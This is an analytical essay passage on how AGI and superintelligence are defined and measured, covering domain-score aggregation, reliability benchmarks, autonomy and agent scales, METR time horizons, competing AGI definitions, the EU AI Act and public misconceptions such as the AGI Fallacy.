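The total also depends on how the domains are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 percent for speed and nothing for memory storage still gets 9 points for speed, and asks whether a system that retains nothing could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Using the lowest domain score instead of the average would reduce GPT-5's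 total from 57 to 0. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total can mislead and recommend publishing the individual domain scores with it.

They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model with a very long prompt can hold an entire software project in its working memory, which partly makes up for having no lasting memory. They consider this expensive and unlikely to work for jobs that take weeks. A workaround that does the job may be good enough for a buyer, but the difference between a workaround and the ability itself matters more for predicting where the system will fail.

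### Famous proofs and miscounted mugs

Current models' most striking weaknesses are on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe writing the questions for Google DeepMind's reliability test, starting from examples of models' elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media. In one question, the model sees a row of coffee mugs and must say how many in front have no steam rising from them.

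The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each of four closely related questions. The five models averaged 86 percent.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, math and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
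| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with other tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55 to 97.5 percent on math and symbols, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision.

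Kelly and colleagues contrast such mistakes with two recent AI achievements in mathematics. One is OpenAI's formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is Levent Alpöge's reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Most people can count mugs in about a minute, but mathematicians had failed to prove even the original Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

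Part of the contrast comes from what counts as success. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chances over k tries are:

at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time: p^k

A model needs to find a proof only once, and a computer can reject the failed attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 500. No one checks the mug count, however, so the model has to be right every time. With independent errors, a model that counts correctly 98 percent of the time has only a 72 percent chance of being right 16 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra has a better chance than this because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

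The test is weaker evidence that people are more reliable than models, because the selection of questions favored people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of four people had solved. Even so, people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how people would do on 16 tries.

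The order of difficulty matters more than the scores. Among the candidate questions, people did worst on math and symbols (76 percent) and best on vision (84 percent). Models did best on math and symbols (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). The two sets of questions overlap only partly, but the models used in writing the test showed the same order on the full set. Because the models' abilities rank in the opposite order from people's, no single human percentile could describe them.

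### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect such profiles. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally plausible, would give a very different number.

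They call a mind "familiar" or "strange" depending on how closely its thinking resembles ours. Octopuses are stranger than dogs, and AI is stranger still, because it has a different architecture and didn't evolve. A strange intelligence will probably fail where people don't.

The main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier labels it wrongly. Critics take this as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

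They conclude that an absurd mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not show that it has broad abilities.

*Humanity's First Exam* gives the first conclusion some support. If a model failed a question because it lacked the ability, it should usually fail similar questions too. Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. When one of the better models made a mistake in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed only one of them. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of 18 models got the same version wrong but made few errors on the other three.

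The second conclusion holds for some systems more than others. Vakde's small network solved 44 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and could do nothing else, so a system can score well on puzzles without any breadth. Among large language models, however, a high score on one benchmark is decent evidence of high scores on others, with an average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data.

This also limits the wider argument against a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that such a scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Abilities correlate weakly across bats, people and calculators but strongly across language models, so a single scale is quite good for comparing current chatbots, though poor for comparing different kinds of mind.

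It is also hard to decide which failures should count. A thousand mistakes across many areas surely prove something, even if one mistake doesn't, but the argument gives no threshold, and its authors doubt that anyone could set one that wasn't arbitrary. In practice, the answer depends on the job. An occasional miscount matters far more in a pharmacy than in a brainstorming session.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to stay ahead of AI in some areas as long as its architecture differs from the brain's. But the specific gaps may not last. Claude Fable 5.2's vision score in the table is twice that of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released about two months earlier.

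### Autonomy

Uneven abilities are a problem with the performance axis. A grid can also omit properties, and writers most often want to add *autonomy*, or how far a system acts without human direction.

Morris and colleagues gave autonomy its own table in "Levels of AGI". Its six levels run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that works entirely on its own. A tool handles small parts of a job that a person controls, while a consultant does substantial work only when asked. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that autonomy in this scheme describes how people and the system interact and isn't a condition for any level of AGI.

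*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. Its running example keeps the model, the tools and the user's request the same at every level and changes only the developer's decisions about when the agent must consult the user.

Autonomy in this sense depends on how a product is designed and used. Claude Fable 5.2 could ask permission before every step in one company and run overnight in another. Autonomy also doesn't require much ability, since a thermostat can control a house's heating for years without supervision.

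*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his definition, full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that this combination would let machines replace people wholesale, and he wants governments to prevent it and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that come close. He would encourage "tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine all three.

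Two systems with the same breadth and performance can pose different risks if one acts more independently than the other. For example, an AI adviser that waits for questions is easier to stop than an equally expert one that pursues a plan for weeks. But the distinction between tools and agents may be hard to enforce if a customer can turn a tool into an agent by changing a few settings.

Aguirre's generality also includes adaptability, so it combines breadth with learning ability. The *Keep the Future Human* chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists both MuZero and GPT-4 as general-purpose AI, although each trained MuZero network plays only one game.

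### Four properties of agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four properties: autonomy, generality, *efficacy*, and *goal complexity*. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. Goal complexity is higher if the agent has to break a goal into parts and balance them.

Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and on where it acts. A program with complete control of a simulation has an efficacy of 3, and so does a robot with very limited powers in the physical world. A program that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that can carry them out, even if both choose the same trades.

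Their generality scale runs as follows:

- *0:* no ability in any domain
- *1:* one specific task, such as a single game
- *2:* a group of closely related tasks, such as board games
- *3:* several domains that need different mental abilities
- *4:* the majority of human cognitive domains
- *5:* every human cognitive task

They apply the four scales to real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
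|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles show differences that a grid of breadth and performance leaves out. Waymo's car does less varied work than ChatGPT-3.5, but it acts in the physical world, where mistakes can be irreversible, and that is a good reason to supervise it more closely.

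On the generality scale, AlphaFold 2 gets a 1, as does each AlphaZero or MuZero network. Gato, which plays games, captions images, holds conversations and controls robots, gets a 3, placing it between a calculator and a person. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also get a 3. Nearly all the progress in language models since 2022 has taken place between level 3, "several" domains, and level 4, "the majority" of them. To decide whether Fable 5.2 has reached 4, someone would have to list the domains and count them, which leads back to the problem of how to divide up tasks.

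The larger omission is performance. AlphaGo's row doesn't show that it beat one of the world's best players, and a Go program that lost to beginners could have the same four numbers. The scheme suits a regulator deciding how to supervise an agent, but a buyer would still need to know how well the agent works.

### Length of task

To estimate goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest looking at how long a task takes people, and cite work by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. In simplified form, the curve is:

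P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

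People understand hours better than percentiles, and hours have no ceiling, so the scale can continue after models pass every exam. The measure also captures a model's ability to plan and to recover from its mistakes, which long jobs require and short test questions miss.

But we can learn little about a model's reliability from its horizon. Suppose two models have a horizon of eight hours, but β is 1.4 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The first succeeds on 95 percent of one-hour tasks and the second on only 70 percent. This is Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' distinction between capability and generality, with human working time as the scale of difficulty.

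The time a task takes people is also a poor measure of its difficulty for AI outside the kinds of work that METR tests. The typical question in *Humanity's First Exam* takes a person about a minute, yet models that can do a day's programming still get some of these questions wrong. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures that could take biologists months to determine in the laboratory, but it can't do a one-minute task of any other kind. A time horizon, like a performance level, therefore needs a label for the range of tasks it covers, such as "software".

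### What another axis costs

Each new axis makes a classification harder to use because it multiplies the number of categories. *Levels of AGI* has 12 cells, and adding its six levels of autonomy would make 72. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales allow 1,296 combinations. Researchers also disagree about which axes to add. *Defining AI Agents* proposes a different set of five dimensions, including learning and the ability to stay consistent over time.

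Adding axes also means that fewer pairs of systems can be ranked. One system is clearly ahead of another only if it is at least as good on every axis. If the axes are unrelated and there are no ties, the probability that two randomly chosen systems can be ranked this way is 1/2^(d − 1), where d is the number of axes. This is 50 percent for two axes, 12.5 percent for four and 0.2 percent for ten. Correlated axes leave more pairs comparable but add less information.

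Zhu's prediction test suggests keeping an axis only if it predicts something the existing ones don't. Efficacy and goal complexity rank Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four examples in the same order, apart from one tie, so one of the two may be redundant. Autonomy and generality rank them very differently. Four examples can't settle the matter, but they are consistent with the ordinary observation that a thermostat needs no supervision while a highly capable chatbot may need a lot.

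Autonomy is therefore the strongest candidate for a third axis, though it should describe a particular use of a system and not the model itself. Uneven abilities call for more detailed reporting on the performance axis rather than another axis. A developer could report a model's level in its best and worst domains, along with how often it gets the same question right when asked repeatedly. For Claude Fable 5.2 on *Humanity's First Exam*, the developer would report 83 percent for its best areas and 62 percent for vision alongside the 93 percent it scores on a single try.

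## Where AGI and ASI fall on the grids

Different writers use AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for different combinations of breadth, performance and learning ability, so people who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### What the definitions of AGI require

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, made learning central to his definition of AGI. In a 2015 book that Morris and colleagues quote, he described AGI as unspecialized AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and it doesn't mention learning.

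*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig, sets a much lower standard for AGI. It argues that the chatbots of that year were competent at nearly any task people do with information, if the task could be stated in words and the result scored. It compares them with ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although today's computers are far faster and more reliable.

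Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher standard in *Keep the Future Human*. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that does essentially every human cognitive task at least as well as the top experts, needs no oversight, and can learn new skills and transfer them to new fields. He notes that no human has this kind of intelligence. His two lower grades are "weak" AGI, for systems at the average human level, and "partial" AGI, for systems at expert level on most tasks.

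*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, requires AGI only to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. METR has used "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as experts, including projects that take months.

| Source | Breadth | Performance | Compared with | Must it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | As wide as a human's | Not stated | A human | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better | Humans, not specified further | No |
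| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Nearly any information task that people can state and score | Competent, with errors | People in general | Yes, from a prompt |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Equal or better | Top experts in each field | Yes, with transfer |
| Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal | The median person | Not as a separate condition |
| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | Expert level | Experts | No |

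Eric Drexler's imaginary machine, which outperforms every expert but learns nothing, would be AGI under the Charter if it worked autonomously, but not under Shanahan's definition. A system that could learn any human job, but only to a mediocre standard, would be AGI under Shanahan's definition, which sets no standard of performance, but not under the Charter.

The definitions that require learning also differ in how long the learning must last. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept a system that can learn a task from a prompt. They consider this ability especially important because it lets a model go beyond the tasks in its training text to any task someone can describe. Shanahan's sentence doesn't specify a duration. If he meant learning that accumulates over years, as it does in people, a model with fixed weights could qualify only if its saved notes count as learning.

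Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with Level 2, "Competent", of the Levels of AGI grid, although that level compares a system with skilled adults rather than the median person. The median person has never drafted a will or read an X-ray, so a system could match that person at both tasks and still be useless to a law firm or a hospital.

Morris and colleagues placed three of these definitions on their own grid: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI at Level 1, Shanahan's at Level 2 and OpenAI's at Level 4, the 99th percentile. They don't explain why OpenAI's belongs so high. A system that did most jobs better than the typical worker would arguably meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter at Level 2. Aguirre's full AGI would be at Level 4 or 5.

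The Charter's AGI is harder to place on Ban's grid, which classifies systems by breadth and learning ability. If the system can't learn, it doesn't fit in any cell, because Ban left out broad systems that can't learn.

### How far above people a superintelligence must be

Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, as Wikipedia quotes it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human performance in nearly every field. On the Levels of AGI grid, an ASI only has to outperform every person, by any margin, on a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might have skills that people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

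Genewein and colleagues say an ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

| Source | Breadth | People to beat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Large |
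| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of tasks | Every individual | Any |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Tens of thousands of experts working together | Better, and at least ten times faster |

Chess ratings illustrate why the margin matters. In a long match against the best human, a player rated 10 points higher would take about 51 percent of the points, and one rated 400 points higher would take about 91 percent. Suppose a system had only the smaller advantage over the best person in every field, from chess to chemistry. It would count as ASI on the Levels of AGI grid because it outperforms everyone, but not as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, because it exceeds the best people only slightly. It would also fail Genewein and colleagues' test, because ten thousand excellent chemists can do more in a decade than one chemist who is slightly better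 than any of them.

Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. If each instance were as good as a typical expert, none would reach the top level of the grid alone, but together they might outperform a whole field of human researchers, at least on problems that are easy to divide among them. The ASI's place on the grid would then depend on whether the tester rated one instance or the whole group.

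One writer's AGI can also be close to another's superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes full AGI as the combined intelligence of large groups of top experts, which is close to what Genewein and colleagues call ASI. Two forecasters who give the same date for AGI could therefore expect very different systems.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which thinks like a person but much faster, has no place of its own on either kind of grid. Suppose a machine thinks exactly like an average accountant but a thousand times faster, and so finishes a year's work of 2,000 hours in two. It does the same range of tasks as the accountant and makes the same mistakes, so a grid of breadth and performance would put both at the 50th percentile. It also needs as many examples as the accountant to learn a new tax rule, so a grid of breadth and learning wouldn't distinguish them either.

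Testers could count speed as part of performance by setting time limits, but the machine's level would then depend on the limit. It would be average if everyone had a week and superhuman if everyone had a minute. Aguirre and Genewein et al. avoid this problem by including speed in their descriptions of superintelligence.

### The case that AGI already exists

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models are AGI. They start from the idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but argue that people recognize clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators,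 which don't.

Chen and colleagues then ask what evidence would convince us that a person was generally intelligent. Johnson describes three tiers, each more demanding than the one before:

- *Turing-test level* means basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment by other San Diego researchers, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.
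- *Expert level* means gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level* means revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They concluded that the best models had reached expert level, and that few humans ever make a revolutionary breakthrough. The case is stronger now than in February, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November is such a breakthrough, at least in mathematics.

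Chen and colleagues also reject several common requirements for AGI, such as being free of errors, knowing everything or working like a brain. They argue that it doesn't need a body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech without being any less intelligent. They also deny that it must set its own goals, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked.

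#### Objections about mechanism

Some critics object that good answers are poor evidence of intelligence unless we know what produced them. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, although only people are. Engineers designed the models and know that training optimizes them to predict the next token. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without inferring understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behavior that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

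This condition seems impossible to meet, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. Vannacci still allows that AGI is possible in principle. Knowing that training rewarded good predictions also doesn't explain how the network makes them. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, but nobody can work out from this how a person does algebra.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument of this type in the comments on Daily Nous. A large enough table listing a reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. It would be absurdly large, since 30 different characters allow about 10^148 possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin thinks the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behavior.

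He is right that behavior alone can't define intelligence in this sense. But the grids classify systems by what they can do, so the table would belong in the same cell as a person who gave the same answers. That classification is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can replace a tax adviser.

#### Objections about reliability and breadth

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an expanded version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that benchmark scores don't establish this competence, partly because developers train models on the tests or similar material.

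In one experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) likewise argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks test only some of them.

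Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI gives each side some support, because it required machines that could replace people at work and acquire general knowledge.

Some of the evidence is out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Quattrociocchi's co-author Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had earlier proposed five tests for AGI, which Morris and colleagues list. One test was turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form, which Claude Fable 5.2 has done for Fermat's Last Theorem. Another was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a language model can't do without a robot.

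Their complaint about reliability has held up better, since Fable 5.2 scores much lower on *Humanity's First Exam* when it has to be right every time.

Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, finds an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues treat breadth. They define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but they dismiss the demand that it handle tasks involving movement and the physical world, calling that demand human-centered. People have to think when they park a car or pack a suitcase, so it would be hard to exclude such tasks as non-cognitive. Leaving them out makes the remaining list easier for a language model.

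#### Objections about learning

Critics also point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, replies that the difference is too large to dismiss, since an infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs.

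The chess example is about performance, while Freschi's point is about learning ability. Chen and colleagues can set learning speed aside because they define AGI by what a system can do. Under a definition like Shanahan's, they would have to show that the models learn well enough and decide whether to assess the finished model or its training.

#### Rejecting the question

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modeling kinds of systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It also argues that recent audits of benchmarks undermine the evidence of progress. The modeling problem may be a serious obstacle to copying a human mind, but most of the definitions in the table require only that a machine do the work. Doubts about benchmarks also don't affect a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

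*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects to asking whether AI has "human-level intelligence" because human intelligence consists of intertwined abilities, and the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Majumdar uses mathematics to reach a similar position, interpreting the success of language models as competence on the mix of prompts and tests that people give them.

### Verdicts on the models of December 2026

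| Definition | Are the best models AGI? | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, since 2023 | Competence on a wide range of information tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Expert-level results in many fields |
| Shanahan | Depends on the kind of learning | Quick learning within a conversation, none that lasts in the weights |
| Genewein and colleagues | No, in their judgment | "Not yet general enough" |
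| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | Under half on a test of remote work |
| METR | No | Months-long projects still out of reach |
| Aguirre, full AGI | No | Far from top-expert level on many tasks |

Genewein and colleagues answer "no" in a version of the paper that also cites an AI-written proof, from November 2026, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing. They agree that current models are superhuman in many respects. Their answer is hard to reconcile with their definition if "most" means a bare majority of cognitive tasks. The median person can't write software, translate Portuguese or solve a differential equation, and the best models do all three well. The answer makes more sense if "most" means nearly all, or if learning and long projects count heavily.

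Whether a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI depends on which work counts as "economically valuable". By the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 is not yet better than people at most remote work. If physical work such as plumbing and nursing also counts, a language model is much further from meeting the definition. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021.

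The main obstacle to meeting METR's definition is the length of the work. Public models have a time horizon of at most 27 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 330 hours in about 13 months, but models would still fail at half of projects that long.

No current model meets any of the three definitions of ASI. Bostrom's definition and that of Genewein and colleagues require superiority in virtually every domain, and current models do too much ordinary office work worse than people to qualify. To count as ASI on the Levels of AGI grid, a model would have to beat every person on most tasks, including tasks that current models still do less well than a competent professional.

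### Choosing the test that decides the claim

It is easier to argue that AGI has arrived if you can choose the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the argument that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. People apply the "well-educated adult" standard in two ways. Some count wins on a chosen list of tasks, while others, including Hendrycks and colleagues, require the adult's level across a full set of mental abilities. The argument meets only the first, easier standard, but it seems more credible because the same phrase also describes the second.

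Suppose a model beats an educated adult on 12 of 20 tasks. A company could accurately announce a perfect score by picking ten of those 12, while a critic could accurately report 20 percent by picking the eight failures and two of the successes.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions of AGI into families and applies them to evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance could support the claim that AGI had been reached. The result for the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI had replaced workers on a large scale, and the models had ranked only as "Emerging" on the Levels of AGI grid. The tests of human mental abilities and of learning new skills both gave negative results. The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which was part of that evidence, has since risen from 24 percent to more than 91 percent.

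The paper proposes setting the test before anyone knows the results, and disclosing who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. This would restrain skeptics as well as companies, because a skeptic can also pick a test so strict that no model could pass it soon. The paper's own ratings are less secure, because a single author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, chose and scored the definitions, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree.

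The definition of AGI can affect contractual rights. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, OpenAI's 2019 terms with Microsoft reportedly let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI, which would affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Keep the Future Human* mentions leaked documents that reportedly set the threshold at AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI. That test requires neither breadth nor learning, so a single narrow product could pass it by earning enough money.

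In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft also kept rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032, and asks how the panel would decide. That question mattered less after April 2026, when the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. That month, OpenAI published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than its 2018 Charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

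### The legal category of general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates broad systems without using the term AGI. Article 3 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many different products. The definition requires breadth and some performance, but no comparison with people and no learning after release.

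The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore use the amount of computing used in training as a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds this amount but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count.

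A borderline model can meet the criterion in one part of the official text but not in another. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters as significantly general if developers trained them by self-supervision on a large amount of data. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, but outside estimates put its training at a few times 10^21 operations, well below the guidelines' threshold.

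The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" required for this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, not with people.

Computing is easier to verify than generality because developers can count or estimate the operations. But it measures what went into a model, and the same amount produces more ability each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, abilities that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 10^24 in 2026, and a new model with them would fall below the threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as the technology improves and designate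 a model below it.

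## How the categories shape public expectations

Most people come across terms such as narrow AI and AGI in news stories, advertisements and short explainers, and use them to guess what machines will do and when. Writers on AI have proposed several ways the terms could mislead people. Experiments and surveys support some of these claims, while others rest on examples.

### The AGI Fallacy

Yuli Ban argued in 2020 that popular accounts of AI left out a category. They described programs that could do one thing and a future machine that could do everything, with nothing in between. People who saw that no existing program could do some difficult task therefore assumed that the task would take AGI. Ban called this the AGI Fallacy. The reasoning has three steps:

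1. Task X requires AGI.
2. AGI is Z years away.
3. X is therefore about Z years away, and a machine that does X will be a sign that AGI has come.

Ban's main example was a five-minute video of a realistic person talking. The software would have to invent a person, make them move naturally, write their words, produce the voice and keep everything consistent throughout. That seems to require AGI, which, according to Ban, most experts did not expect before 2045. People who reasoned this way would have concluded that preparing for fake videos could wait decades.

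The videos came much sooner. By 2024, companies such as Synthesia and HeyGen were selling software that turned a typed script into several minutes of video of a lifelike presenter reading it. A chatbot could write the script. No single system did the whole job, and the video software could do little besides make videos.

Chess is an older example. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human player would be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry rather than play chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

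The mistake is in step 1, because a task that required AGI could not be done before AGI arrived. Even modest doubt about that step changes a forecast a lot. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If they are certain that a task requires AGI, they can give the task at most a 5 percent chance of being done by then. But if they think there is a 30 percent chance that a more limited system could do it, and a 50 percent chance that such a system would arrive in time, the task's chance rises to 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5, or 18.5 percent.

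Some of the evidence since 2020 favors Ban less clearly. The systems that learned to write software and explain tax law were broad language models, so people who thought these tasks needed more than narrow AI were right. Levent Alpöge used a language model, Claude, to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he released in November 2026. Anyone who expected such a proof to require AGI was wrong under METR's definition, which current models don't meet, but could claim to be right under the definition used by Chen and colleagues, who think AGI already exists.

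The examples are also selective, because people remember the tasks that machines did early and forget the ones they still can't do. Running a company for a year without help, for example, may turn out to need something close to AGI. Ban's argument is a good reason to check step 1 each time, but it doesn't show that the step is always false, and Ban didn't count how often people reason this way.

Ban also noticed that the missing category kept people from discussing what a system could do. When Ban described a system as increasingly general, some listeners heard "general AI" and concluded that AGI was close. Others replied that the system was nothing like AGI and dismissed the subject as science fiction.

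### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a technology AI, or intelligent, once it works. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Ban says people believe a task requires true AI until a program does it, then call the program just a classifier, a tree search or some statistics. Ban joked that "NAI", short for narrow AI, might as well stand for "not AI".

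AI progress could look slower than it is if people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Suppose people list 20 tasks that they think require real intelligence. Over ten years, machines learn to do 15 of them, and people cross these off and add five harder ones. Machines can do none of the ten tasks on the new list, so someone who sees only that list would conclude that AI had made no progress.

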